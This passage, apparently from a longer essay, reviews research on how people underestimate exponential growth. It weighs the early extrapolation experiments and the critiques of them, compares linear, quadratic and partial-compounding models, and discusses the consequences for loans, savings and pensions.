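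This is less than a hundredth of the correct price, and it corresponds to inflation of about 16 percent a year. The participants had the starting price, the rate and the number of years in front of them. They couldn't reasonably object that they had a different kind of growth in mind, so their mistake was a calculation error in the sense used above. (The question is again a severe one, with an rt of nearly 7.)

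These participants were Canadians, who had lived with low inflation. Keren also tested Israelis, who had recently lived through very high inflation. The Israelis underestimated too, but by significantly less. A further experiment, after Israel had changed its currency, confirmed the difference. *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (Keren, 1984), a reply to Jones, describes the effect as a more realistic sense of the growth rate that is "still not large enough". Jones and Keren disagreed about which formula best describes the answers but agreed that experience with inflation improves them.

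A comparison between two countries can't prove that inflation made the difference, since Canadians and Israelis differ in other ways. But if inflation is the explanation, that is evidence against the bias being a fixed feature of the human mind. The experienced participants in 1975 had mostly become more willing to name large numbers, while the Israelis seem to have gained some feeling for the rate itself, perhaps because they saw prices compound whenever they went shopping.

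### Hamann's critique and the 1975 result

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and points out that researchers were citing it more and more often. Teichman and Zamir connect the critique with the ambiguity of the number series, which can be continued in more than one way. Hamann also concludes that even experienced researchers readily "underestimate exponential dynamics".

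The result also depends on the normative value. If that value was too low, the participants underestimated by even more than Wagenaar and Sagaria thought. Ninety percent of the participants answered below half the normative value, so none of them could have been right unless it was more than double the correct value.

A miscount of one year changes this norm by a factor of 2.72, so a student could easily double the value by accident. The instructions in the 1978 experiment left room for such a miscount. They gave, for example, five observations from the last five years and asked for the value after another five. Wagenaar and Timmers counted four steps beyond the last observation, the same distance as from the first value to the last, which makes the correct answer about 8,100. A student who took the observations as yearly and counted five more years would have aimed for 22,026.

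Rounding adds a little more uncertainty to the pollution index. The printed numbers do not grow by exactly the same factor each year: 7 is 2.33 times 3, but 20 is 2.86 times 7. Carrying forward the last ratio, 148 to 55, gives about 20,900, while using the average growth over the whole series gives about 19,400.

None of this could make the typical answer accurate. Even against a norm of 8,100, an answer between 400 and 650 is only 5 to 8 percent of the correct value. The ninety percent figure is less reliable, because a wrong norm shifts the threshold and so changes how many participants fell below it.

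A more serious problem, which Jones pointed out in 1979, is that the participants were never told the rule behind the numbers. Jones argues that without that rule, an exponential continuation is no more correct than the one a participant chooses. As pure mathematics, this is correct. The simplest polynomial that passes through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 4,353 five years later, about a fifth of the exponential value. A participant who answered 4,353 would have continued the series validly but would still have counted among the ninety percent.

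So the ambiguity could account for roughly a factor of five of the shortfall. Typical answers of 400 to 650 are also too low for the polynomial, by a factor of about seven to eleven. Gentler curves don't fit the data. The best-fitting quadratic reaches only about 950, close to people's answers, but it makes the pollution index negative in the second year, when the actual figure was 7. In one condition of the 1978 study, the ambiguity explains the whole shortfall. The students saw only three values, and their typical answer of 780 was slightly above the polynomial's 737, so it seems unfair to call it a misperception.

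Jones's argument can also be taken too far. The values in the pollution series nearly triple each year. Someone who has seen compound growth before has good reason to expect this to continue, so missing the pattern still counts as a recognition error.

### Which findings hold up

The main finding, that people underestimate exponential growth, still holds because it does not depend on the 1975 study. In Keren's price problem, the rule was explicit and the correct answer is easy to check, yet the median estimate was less than 1 percent of it. The Swiss students who knew the daily growth rate of infections also gave estimates that were far too low. A miscalculated correct answer or an ambiguous series cannot explain these results. Keren treats the underestimation as well documented, and even Jones, the sharpest early critic, accepts that the price estimates were far too low.

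The early experiments also gave participants no comparable linear series, so it is hard to tell whether people misjudge exponential growth in particular or are simply cautious about extending any trend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene made this comparison in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), asking 521 people to extend both linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. The participants' linear extrapolations were precise and largely unbiased, so general caution is a poor explanation for the underestimates, at least with graphs.

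The bias can be very large or disappear, depending on the task. The typical answer was 2 or 3 percent of the norm for the pollution index, under 1 percent for Keren's prices and more than 9 percent for three values in 1978. These figures all come from tasks with steep growth and large amounts of compounding. *Children's intuitive mathematics* (2007) used a different task with 160 people, comparing adults with children aged 7 to 13, and found that the adults and the 13-year-olds estimated exponential growth in line with the correct values. Even some of the seven-year-olds could tell that it would outpace linear growth. A percentage from one of the early studies is therefore not a reliable correction for someone's forecast.

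The other early results have less evidence behind them. The advantage of falling series appears with both numbers and graphs, but both experiments were small and come from a single paper. The statistical evidence that extra observations make answers worse is modest, but the objection about the missing rule does not apply to it, because extra values raise the polynomial norm while the answers go down. The evidence for an effect of living with inflation rests on a comparison between countries. Wagenaar, Timmers and Keren also all worked at some point at the Institute for Perception in Soesterberg, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate laboratories would be.

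### Growth that nothing would stop

The instructions in these experiments told participants to assume that the trend would continue. The students in Utrecht had to suppose that "nothing will stop this decreasing trend". Those in Leiden had to predict the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and Keren's participants had to assume that inflation would stay at the same rate. Without such a condition, a low answer might only have meant that the participant expected growth to slow.

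But it also means that the experiments never tested the third premise of the argument from linear intuition, that growth will continue over the forecast period. The experimenters supplied that premise. A participant with an excellent sense of when real growth runs into limits got no credit for it, and anyone who let that sense affect the answer would have looked biased. Some participants may have done this despite the instructions. A pollution index that grows more than 7,000-fold in nine years is hard to take seriously, and a student with 20 or 30 seconds for each problem might well have written down a number that seemed possible.

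The instructions in Leiden listed pollution, inflation and energy consumption as processes with "marked growth tendencies" that citizens should perceive correctly. But perceiving past growth correctly is not enough to forecast such processes. Someone who perfectly extrapolated American electricity use, Bartlett's example, would have been badly wrong. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth occur where resources or space are limited, so a logistic curve may be the better model in the long run. The participants in Utrecht, Leiden and Canada were poor at working out what unchecked growth leads to. The experiments did not test whether they would have been worse than an exponential formula at forecasting growth that could slow or stop.

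## Whether people really extrapolate in straight lines

Kurzweil claims that people expect each coming period to add as much as the last one did. Experiments find that people underestimate exponential growth, but many rules produce low answers and only some of them are linear. The experiments therefore support his claim only if they show which rule people follow. Psychologists and economists have proposed several such rules.

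### The right kind of rule with too small a factor

Wagenaar's own account was not linear. Suppose a series follows e^(bx), so that each step multiplies it by e^b. According to the model that Timmers and Wagenaar took over from the 1975 study, people instead multiply at each step by

αe^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α is a general readiness to name large numbers, whatever the growth rate. Someone with α = 1 and β = 1 extrapolates perfectly. For most participants, β was about 0.2 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. On the pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55, 148), where b = 1, a person with α = 1 who sees the numbers would therefore multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and a person who sees the graph by only 1.04.

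Both of these people are still forecasting exponential growth, but at a much lower rate. The evidence comes from participants who made a forecast for every year and used the same multiplier each time. A linear extrapolator's multiplier would shrink, because adding a fixed amount to a growing total raises it by a smaller and smaller proportion. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people use "the correct rule but the wrong parameters".

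That is a generous description of their own 1978 results. When they fitted the model to the Leiden students' answers, β was −0.09, 0.07 and 0.03 for series of three, five and seven values. With β that close to zero, the students' multiplier hardly depended on how steep the growth was. Someone who multiplies by roughly the same factor however steep the series is knows that the numbers will get large but doesn't understand much about exponential growth.

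### One series, several rules

A single answer about the pollution index reveals little about how a person extrapolates. The table gives several rules' forecasts for the next value and the value five steps later.

| Rule | Next value | Five steps on |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting straight line through all five values | 148 | 283 |
| Wagenaar's model with α = 1 and β = 0.2 | 181 | 402 |
| Repeating the last increase, which was 93 | 241 | 613 |
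| Wagenaar's model with α = 1.1 and β = 0.2 | 199 | 648 |
| Simple interest on 148 at the true growth rate, 172 percent | 402 | 1,419 |
| Quadratic through the last three values | 299 | 1,483 |
| Exponential | 403 | 22,026 |

Typical answers lay between 400 and 650. A participant who answers 613 may have added the last increase, 93, five times or multiplied by about 1.33 five times, and an experimenter can't tell which from that number alone. Adding 93 each year gives 241, 334, 427, 520 and 613, while multiplying by 1.33 starts at 197 and gains more each year. An experimenter therefore needs predictions for several years, or for several different series, to identify the rule.

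"Linear" is also a vague term. Three of the rules in the table produce a straight line, but their forecasts differ by up to a factor of five. Extending the average trend gives 283, applying today's growth rate to today's level gives 1,419, and repeating the latest increase gives a figure between the two.

The 1978 experiment offers a better test, because it showed the same curve as three, five or seven values. In each case the students had to look as far ahead as the series reached back. A straight line that repeated the last increase would give 404, 520 and 580, while the typical answers were about 780, 440 and 320. The answers were nearly twice as high as the line with three values and little more than half as high with seven. With five values, typical answers were between 82 and 84 percent of the line for all four growth rates. If Wagenaar and Timmers had tested only series of five values,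 a linear rule would look like a good account of what people do.

### Jones, Keren and an object costing $20.70

Jones thought that people fit the simplest polynomial they can to a series. For a series that speeds up, this is a quadratic, in which the increase itself grows by a fixed amount each period. So on Jones's theory, people notice that exponential growth accelerates, but they treat it as quadratic.

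Jones and Keren disagreed about this in 1984, using Keren's problem about the price of a $3.00 object after 13 years of 70 percent inflation. The correct answer was $2,971, and the median answer was $20.70. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40. Keren, following Wagenaar, could match the median exactly, but only by treating participants as if the object started at $5.73 and its price rose for 2.43 years. Jones objected that people who have been told the real price and number of years have no reason to use different ones. This objection is strong if the model is supposed to describe how people think, but it matters less if the model only summarises their answers.

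Jones also argued from the difference between countries. The Canadians' answers fell below the quadratic and the Israelis' rose above it, as one would expect if living with high inflation had taught the Israelis that prices grow faster than a polynomial. Keren replied that the exponential model yields the same pattern if one moves the dividing line a little, so the prediction favoured neither theory. They also disagreed about which theory was simpler. Jones had counted one parameter for the polynomial model and two for the exponential, but Keren counted three in the quadratic that Jones actually fitted. Keren conceded that one could not tell from the existing data, including his own, which computation people perform.

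Neither of the 1984 papers tests a straight line on this problem. The price had last risen by $1.24, and thirteen more increases of that size bring it to $19.12, which is much closer to the median than the quadratic prediction is. Of all the early results, this one looks the most linear. But a straight line can't explain the Israelis' answers, which were above the quadratic prediction and so even further above the linear one.

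### Simple interest

The economists Stango and Zinman define the bias as a tendency to "linearize", but their general model doesn't require people to extrapolate in straight lines. According to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the model requires that perceived growth is accurate when the bias is zero, gets smaller as the bias gets larger, and is never negative, along with a few similar conditions. Both a straight line and Wagenaar's small multiplier satisfy these conditions. Levy and Tasoff object that the model could even count someone as biased for being unable to add up a list of payments.

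Their own model is narrower. It treats a person as if they had split an investment between an account that compounds and an account that pays simple interest. If c is the share that compounds, i the interest rate and T the number of periods, the person expects each dollar to become

(1 + ci)^T + (1 − c)iT

(Levy and Tasoff call this share α, but it is unrelated to Wagenaar's α.) When c is 1, the person's estimate is correct. When c is 0, the formula reduces to 1 + iT, which is a straight line. For $100 growing at 10 percent over 20 periods, the correct answer is $673, while a person with c = 0.5 expects $365, and a person with c = 0 expects $300.

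Levy and Tasoff estimated c for 561 members of a representative American panel, who answered ten questions and earned money for accuracy. For 33 percent of them, c was within a thousandth of zero. Only 4 percent were fully correct, and the median c was 0.53. Of the 126 untreated participants who had a c of zero, 78 had a c of zero again on further questions. People also averaged rates that should be compounded. In one question, the rate alternated so that its arithmetic average was positive but the asset ended exactly where it began, and 58 percent of participants thought the asset would grow.

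This is the strongest evidence that some people literally follow a linear rule, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by intuition. The participants had a week to answer at home, with any calculator they liked. Giving the exact simple-interest answer to question after question takes arithmetic, so many of these people probably calculated it with the wrong formula. The median participant does not think linearly. A person with c = 0.53 expects interest to earn interest, but too little of it. Over a long enough period, that person's forecast approaches exponential growth at about half the true rate, which is close to what Wagenaar proposed.

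The models differ on the first period. Wagenaar's implies that people go wrong immediately, before anything compounds. Levy and Tasoff asked what $100 becomes after one period at 4 percent, and 75 percent correctly answered $104. They count this as evidence against Wagenaar's model, and they are right for problems that state the rate. But someone who has to work out the rate from 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 may well underestimate the next value. The same person could make both the calculation error that the economists' model describes and the recognition error that Wagenaar's describes.

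People's guesses about the coronavirus also look linear. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked participants for the number of cases on each of the past five days in March 2020. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as happens when a straight line is drawn across a curve. But the participants were estimating past figures, which they might have seen in the news. A few of them did include the acceleration, so the average doesn't describe every participant.

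### Falling series

An exponential decline flattens over time, so a straight line drawn from its latest values falls too fast. The pollution index in reverse (22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403) drops by 694 in its last step. If it kept dropping by 694 a year, it would reach −291 after one year and −3,067 after five, when the correct value is 3. People who extrapolate linearly should therefore overestimate the decline, but the students in Utrecht underestimated it. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that linear extrapolation could not explain their results.

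They added that any polynomial would exaggerate the fall. A straight line does, but the quadratic, which Jones favoured, turns upward when drawn through the last three values and reaches about 14,800. Neither rule comes close to the students' answers, whereas a constant multiplier fits them well, with β between 0.54 and 0.65 for the median student.

In 20 of the 21 series in that experiment, repeating the last drop for five years leads to a number below zero. A student who would extend a straight line elsewhere could see that an index cannot be negative, and had to try something else. The experiment shows that people won't follow a straight line to an absurd result, but it doesn't show that they never start with a straight line.

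Levy and Tasoff's participants erred in the linear direction. On questions about assets that lose a fixed percentage each period, twice as many people underestimated the final value as overestimated it. Someone who subtracts 10 percent of the original $100 five times gets $50, but the correct answer is $59. The results probably conflict because the questions took different forms. People given a percentage tend to multiply it by the number of periods, which they have no reason to do when shown a column of shrinking numbers.

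### Curves on a graph

People can recognize the shape of a trend and use it to predict what comes next, even when the shape isn't a straight line. The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleague Lorenzo Ciccione tested this in 2021, in an experiment that Dehaene (2025) describes in *La perception des graphiques*, a lecture course at the Collège de France. Participants saw scatterplots that followed a straight line, a line with a bend in it, a quadratic or a wave, and placed a dot where they thought the data would go next. All the curves had the same slope at the right-hand edge, so people who simply continued that slope would have treated them alike. Participants instead put the dot in different places for different curves.

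In a 2022 experiment, Ciccione and colleagues tested whether exponential curves belong to this repertoire. They varied the kind of growth, the axis, the amount of noise in the data, and whether participants answered by pointing or by naming a number. Participants consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Dehaene reports that they judged it properly with both ways of answering when the curve was clean. The researchers could explain the errors with a model of an otherwise ideal observer who occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic.

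This revives Jones's idea in a more modest form, since people fall back on a quadratic only some of the time and only when the data could fit one. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that intuition is linear, because a person who sees a quadratic expects growth to keep speeding up. Their forecast is still too low, and far too low over a long period, even though they have noticed the acceleration. Participants who knew more mathematics made smaller errors, so the difficulty is at least partly due to a lack of education.

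A logarithmic axis also reduced the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that estimates were much better on a logarithmic axis, and that they were accurate for growth rates of around 31 percent. On such an axis, people only have to extend a straight line, which they do well.

Linear habits can even make forecasts too high. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants looked at invented COVID-19 figures for three countries. With a logarithmic axis, 96 percent correctly judged which of two countries the third would resemble, compared with 60 percent with an ordinary axis. But many read the logarithmic axis as if it were an ordinary one. A point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 stands for about 300, but only 42 percent read it correctly, and many took it for 500. When participants predicted future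 case numbers, those with the ordinary axis went too low and those with the logarithmic axis went too high.

### Knowing the rule and using it

Research on function learning studies how people learn the relation between two quantities from examples. A participant sees an input, guesses the output and hears the correct answer. After some practice, the participant has to predict outputs for inputs beyond the range of the examples. These predictions follow a straight line so often that theorists have built linear extrapolation into their models. In one model, the learner recalls the two most relevant examples and draws a line through them. In another, the learner stores short straight segments and picks a suitable one for each prediction.

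Psychologists had usually taken poor extrapolation as a sign that a participant hadn't learned the rule. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, tested that assumption on 511 people recruited online. The participants followed three colonies of bacteria that shrank slowly at first and then faster and faster, along an upside-down exponential curve. After eight observations, they predicted the next five. They also chose which of six graphs best described the change.

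Among those whose predictions followed a straight line through the last two observations, 61 percent chose an exponential picture and 24 percent chose a linear one. Even among people who predicted no further change, 46 percent chose an exponential picture. Guessing would have given 33 percent. Many participants had apparently noticed that the decline was speeding up but made predictions that didn't reflect it.

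Wagenaar and Timmers divided extrapolation into finding the rule and applying it, and held that people mostly fail at finding it. Said and Fischer's participants often seemed to find the rule but fail to apply it, so Wagenaar and Timmers may have put the fault in the wrong place. A second experiment, with 660 people, gave this some support. At least half of the participants who drew a colony's future course on a grid showed a grasp of its shape, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who typed numbers. Putting all the earlier values on the screen didn't help the people who typed, so forgetting is not the explanation.

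The size of this gap is uncertain. Half the drawings passed under a lenient criterion, but when the researchers required every part of the drawing to steepen, only 20 percent passed for one colony and 29 percent for the other. The picture test is also crude. Of the people whose numerical predictions were good, only 65 percent chose an exponential picture, hardly more than among those who had drawn a straight line. The results still show that a person can make a linear forecast while knowing that the process isn't linear, and this narrower finding matters for the argument from linear intuition.

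### A linear default and a logarithmic number sense

The best evidence that people lean towards straight lines comes from an experiment that didn't involve forecasting growth. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had participants learn the relation between two quantities from examples and then make predictions. Each participant's predictions became the examples for the next person in a chain. The chains began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or pairs matched at random. Nearly all of them ended with a straight line, usually a rising one.

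Each handover loses some information about the original relation, and the next learner fills the gap with whatever seems natural. If learners combine what they see with their prior expectations as probability theory prescribes, the influence of the original data gradually fades and the answers come to reflect those expectations. The experiment therefore suggests that people assume a rising straight line when they have little else to go on. It does not show that they see a line when the data plainly curve, because the line emerged over a succession of people, each working from someone else's imperfect answers. The task also involved no quantity growing over time.

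Research on how people picture numbers suggests that intuition is not always linear. Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues (2008) asked the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon, many of whom had little or no schooling, to place quantities on a line with one dot at one end and ten at the other. The Mundurucu spaced the quantities roughly logarithmically, with more room between small numbers than between large ones, so that about three came near the middle. American adults spaced numerals evenly, but they too compressed the scale when they saw more dots than they could easily count. Children in Western countries also begin with a compressed scale, which becomes more linear as they go through school.

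A series that keeps doubling rises in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. If untrained people think of numbers logarithmically, their sense of quantity suits exponential growth fairly well, and they learn in school the even spacing of numbers that makes such growth look strange. That would be a problem for the evolutionary version of Kurzweil's claim, which says that our minds evolved on the savannah to think linearly.

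This evidence has limits. Cicchini and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding, Explain Nonlinear Number-to-Space Mapping*, attribute the compressed scale to people's uncertainty about the quantities and to their prior assumptions, so there may be no built-in logarithmic scale. Placing dots on a line is also a very different task from predicting prices. A person might judge 100 and 200 to be as far apart as 200 and 400 and still be unable to estimate the result of ten doublings. But the evenly spaced number line becomes more common with schooling, which anyone who says that linear thinking is innate has to explain.

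### What "intuition is linear" can mean

Read literally, the first premise says that people expect the same amount to be added in every period. That is true of some people in some tasks, but not of people in general. About a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants answered that way when they knew the interest rate. The Leiden students' estimates were above or below the straight line depending on how many values they saw, the median Swiss student's estimate was well above it, and people looking at a clean exponential curve judged it about right.

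The premise is easier to defend as a claim about what people assume by default. They tend to assume a straight line when the evidence is thin or noisy, or when they have noticed the curve but not worked out its consequences. That may describe someone giving an offhand opinion about computers in 2050, but it is much less likely to describe a specialist who has looked at decades of data, and these experiments don't justify generalizing from one to the other.

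Writers also use "linear" loosely for any forecast well below the exponential one. The experiments support this use best, since they repeatedly found low answers, but it doesn't describe how the forecaster reached the answer. The right correction depends on that, because someone who left out compounding needs to be shown it, while evidence about the growth rate is what's needed if they compounded at a lower rate.

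Asking for forecasts at more than one date would often distinguish linear extrapolation from an expectation of slower exponential growth. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and a sceptic expects it to reach 150 in five years. If the sceptic then says 200 for ten years and 300 for twenty, the forecast is linear, and it is fair to ask why the percentage growth rate should fall. If the answers are 225 and 506, the sceptic is already forecasting exponential growth and disagrees only about its speed. Answers of 180 and 200 fit neither pattern and suggest that the sceptic expects something to limit the growth.

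## Compound interest and debt, where the growth rule is known

A savings account or a loan has a stated interest rate, so the type of growth is known. Once the rate and the period are fixed, the final sum can be calculated, and people who get it wrong can lose money. The bias is hardest to dispute here, and economists have been able to study whether people who miscalculate compound interest also end up poorer.

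### A loan at 1 percent a day

The leading British payday lender once advertised its loans at "1 percent per day", according to Levy and Tasoff. Suppose someone borrows £100 at that rate and the lender adds the unpaid interest to the debt every day. A borrower who thinks linearly expects the debt to grow by £1 a day.

| Days unpaid | Linear estimate | Actual debt | Linear as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
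| 30 | £130 | £135 | 96% |
| 90 | £190 | £245 | 78% |
| 180 | £280 | £600 | 47% |
| 365 | £465 | £3,778 | 12% |

Someone who ignores compounding and repays after a month misjudges the cost by only £5, so this error can't explain much about why people take out one-month loans. The error becomes expensive when the debt stays unpaid for several months. From January 2015 the British regulator capped the cost of these loans at 0.8 percent a day in simple interest, and the linear calculation is correct for simple interest.

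Levy and Tasoff point out that companies gain by choosing the period over which they quote a rate. A lender does best with a short period, because borrowers who think linearly underestimate how much a small daily rate compounds. For the same reason, a company selling investments does best with a long one. A return of 5.4 percent a year comes to 30 percent over five years, but a linear thinker who sees the yearly rate expects only 27 percent.

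### Whether bad compounders end up poorer

Stango and Zinman, who gave the bias its most common definition, were also the first to look for it in household finances. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early version of their work, used a quiz from a 1983 survey of about 4,000 American households. Interviewers asked people to imagine buying furniture listed at $1,000 and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments, then asked how much they would pay in total and what interest rate that implied.

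The most common total was $1,200. This implies an annual rate of about 35 percent rather than 20 percent, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month and so owes only a little over half of the $1,000 on average. The most common answer for the rate was 18 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of respondents gave the rate that their own total implied, and more than 99 percent of the wrong answers were too low. Forgetting that the debt shrinks explains only some of these errors, since 778 people gave the simple rate (20 percent in this example) while 3,066 gave an even lower one.

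Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, report that households with larger errors on the quiz borrowed more, saved less and favoured shorter maturities, after controlling for many other household characteristics. But the quiz is a crude measure of how well someone can work out compound interest. Levy and Tasoff object that it was a single question with no reward for accuracy, and that the answer depends on what people believe about typical interest rates.

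The early version's figures show a further problem. The rates people named hardly differed between the most and least accurate households, so nearly all of the variation in measured bias came from the totals they guessed. A household that expected to pay $1,500 for the furniture therefore counted as more biased than one that expected to pay $1,200. People who have only had access to expensive credit might well expect the higher figure, and they might be in debt for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

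A later study by Stango and Zinman, which Levy and Tasoff summarise, gives better evidence that the error itself costs borrowers money. Before the United States required lenders to disclose the annual rate, people who did badly on the quiz paid higher rates on their loans. Where the government enforced disclosure, the gap in rates between the most and least biased borrowers narrowed. Disclosure spares borrowers some of the arithmetic without making them better at it, so the narrowing is what one would expect if lenders had been charging more to customers who couldn't work out the rate.

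### Saving over a lifetime

Levy and Tasoff worked out how the bias should affect a person's spending and saving over a lifetime. At 9 percent interest per period, $100 grows to $237 in ten periods, but someone who ignores compounding expects $190, so saving looks less rewarding than it is. The same mistake makes future income look too valuable. This person thinks they would need about $125 today to have $237 in ten periods, when $100 is enough, so a promise of $237 later makes them feel richer than they are.

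In the model, people who receive all their wealth late in life always spend too much at the start. For others the result is less certain, because a person who expects poor returns might save more to reach the same target. Savers and borrowers both have to keep changing their plans, because savers find more in the account than they expected and borrowers find a larger debt. Levy and Tasoff simulated a worker on a typical American income and estimated that ignoring compounding completely would cost between 2.8 and 5.2 percent of income.

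Levy and Tasoff then compared their measure of the bias with actual wealth. They could match financial records to answers for 296 of the 569 Americans who completed their experiment. Among people of similar income, age and education, those who compounded correctly had between 55 and 90 percent more assets than those who ignored compounding, depending on how the sample was weighted. These estimates are imprecise; given its standard error, the 55 percent figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 120 percent. Levy and Tasoff also warn that the link may not be causal, or may run the other way, since people with savings have more opportunity to learn how savings grow.

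*Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with 2,315 Americans. Of these, 32 percent treated growth as linear, 39 percent compounded too little, 20 percent were accurate and 9 percent overestimated. The accurate share is five times what Levy and Tasoff found, but Goda and colleagues counted a wider range of answers as accurate. Offering 67 people five times the usual reward made no significant difference to the bias.

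Goda and colleagues found that people whose bias was one standard deviation higher had about $20,000, or 11 percent, less in retirement savings at age 65. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, financial literacy and cognitive ability, so the bias seems to be more than just low intelligence. But their test of cognitive ability had only five questions, and controlling for such a short test can't remove every difference in ability.

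It is also unclear how the bias would lower people's savings. If people save too little because they underestimate the returns, the more biased should pay less into their retirement accounts each year, but Goda and colleagues found no evidence that they do. They did find that more biased people used payday loans more often. An earlier version by Goda, Levy and colleagues, *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, estimated that retirement savings would rise by 12 percent if people lost both this bias and the tendency to overvalue the present, or by as much as 70 percent after a correction for noisy measurement. Both figures assume that the biases cause the lower savings. The bias probably costs some households money, but no estimate of the amount is very reliable.

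### Putting money aside every year

Most people build up a pension through regular payments, and they judge these much worse than a single deposit. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, put both kinds of question to 77 members of the public who had volunteered for an Irish television programme about money. For €1,000 left at 5 percent for 20 years, the correct answer is €2,653 and the median estimate was 84 percent of that. (McGowan and colleagues equate this with a linear answer, but a straight line gives €2,000, or 75 percent. It gives 84 percent at 15 years.)

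They also asked about paying in €1,000 every year. After 40 years the fund would hold €126,840, but the median estimate was roughly €43,000, about a third of that. The payments alone come to €40,000. Someone who credited each payment with simple interest would have said €81,000, so ignoring compounding accounts for only a little over half of a typical participant's error. People also seem to lose track of how much they are paying in. Levy and Tasoff found the same thing in their questions about regular saving, where a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the contributions.

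Experts did much better. McGowan and colleagues gave 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology 30 seconds, without calculators, to say what €1,000 would become after 30 years at 5 percent. The median answer was €4,500, and the correct one is €4,322. For yearly payments of €1,000, the median was €75,000 and the correct answer is €69,761. Individual answers were often far off, and a quarter of those for the single deposit were nearly four times too high or worse, but the answers did not tend to be too low. The group was small and unusual, but its results are a reason not to assume that specialists share the general public's bias.

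### Confidence, spreadsheets and calculators

People who know they are bad at compounding can ask an adviser or use a calculator, so the bias does most harm to those who don't realise they have it. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested this on 96 students in California. They answered 32 questions about growing assets without tools, and could earn up to $25 for accuracy on one question picked at random. They also said how much they would pay for the correct answer, under rules that made it best to bid what they thought the answer was worth.

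Without help, students earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86 percent were overconfident, and the most biased students tended to be the most overconfident. Part of that pattern comes from the measure itself, because it cannot count a student who gets everything right as overconfident.

Students would also pay about $4.50 for a spreadsheet, although those who received one earned only 14 cents more than those who didn't. The groups were small, so the spreadsheet might have been worth a dollar or two, but probably not $4.50. Students were willing to overpay for a tool they thought they could use, which helps to rule out the explanation that they made the low offers because they disliked spending money in an experiment.

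Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) measured confidence more directly in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They asked 76 German business students, who had studied compound interest the year before, how likely each of their answers was to fall within 10 percent of the correct one. Without a calculator, the students estimated a 37 percent chance on average, but 8 percent of their answers were that close.

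The students then answered the same questions with a calculator. On simple questions, such as the future value of one investment, 89 percent of the answers were now close enough. On questions about savings plans with yearly payments, only 10 percent were, since the students still had to know what to calculate. When they bid for the calculator, they offered between €8 and €9 for every kind of question, though it raised their earnings by €8.23 on the simple ones and by €1.62 on savings plans. Even with the calculator, they gave themselves a 59 percent chance of being right about savings plans.

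Levy and Tasoff argue that the people who most need financial advice are the least likely to seek it, and these findings might support that. But Stango and Zinman found that more biased households used financial advice more, and benefited more from it. How people bid for answers in a laboratory may poorly predict who asks for help with a mortgage, because people have other reasons to want advice about a mortgage.

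### Teaching people to compound

Information alone sometimes helps very little. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate, which made the simpler questions almost trivial. Their answers were no better than those of the 384 people who didn't see it. Everyone could already use any tool at home, so those who would have used the graph well may not have needed it.

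Teaching people a method works better. McGowan and colleagues describe a study by Eric Eisenstein and Stephen Hoch, who found that experts often relied on the "rule of 72", which is similar to the rule of 70 for doubling times. At 5 percent interest, it gives a doubling time of 14.4 years, so €1,000 doubles about twice in 30 years and reaches a little over €4,000, close to the correct €4,322. When Eisenstein and Hoch taught the rule to people who hadn't known it, more of them answered a savings question correctly.

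There is also some evidence that teaching changes what people do with their money. In a field experiment in rural China, Changcheng Song found that explaining compound interest face to face increased contributions to a pension scheme. In an American experiment, employees who saw projections of their retirement income saved more. Such experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of biased and unbiased households. But they don't completely isolate the effect of compounding, because an explanation or a projection also reminds people to think about retirement. McGowan and colleagues found that practising with a pension calculator reduced people's underestimation only partly, and mainly among the better educated and those without a pension.

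### When the growth rate is random

Investments rarely grow by the same percentage every year. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) studied an asset that either gains 70 percent or loses 60 percent in each period, with equal probability. It starts at 10,000, and the investor has to hold it for 12 periods.

The average change is a gain of 5 percent a period, so the mean final value is 10,000 × 1.05^12, or about 17,960. But a rise followed by a fall multiplies the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, a loss of nearly a third. A typical path has six rises and six falls and ends at 10,000 × 0.68^6, or about 989. This is the median, so the asset is as likely to end above it as below it. A few very lucky paths pull the mean far above the median. For example, twelve rises in a row, which have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening, would turn the 10,000 into 5.8 million.

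Ensthaler and colleagues offered participants €20 for correctly betting on the range in which an asset's value would end. The asset had an 80 percent chance of ending at 6,400 or less, but only 6 percent of participants chose that range. The most popular range, chosen by 43 percent, was 12,800 to 19,200, which contains the asset's mean final value.

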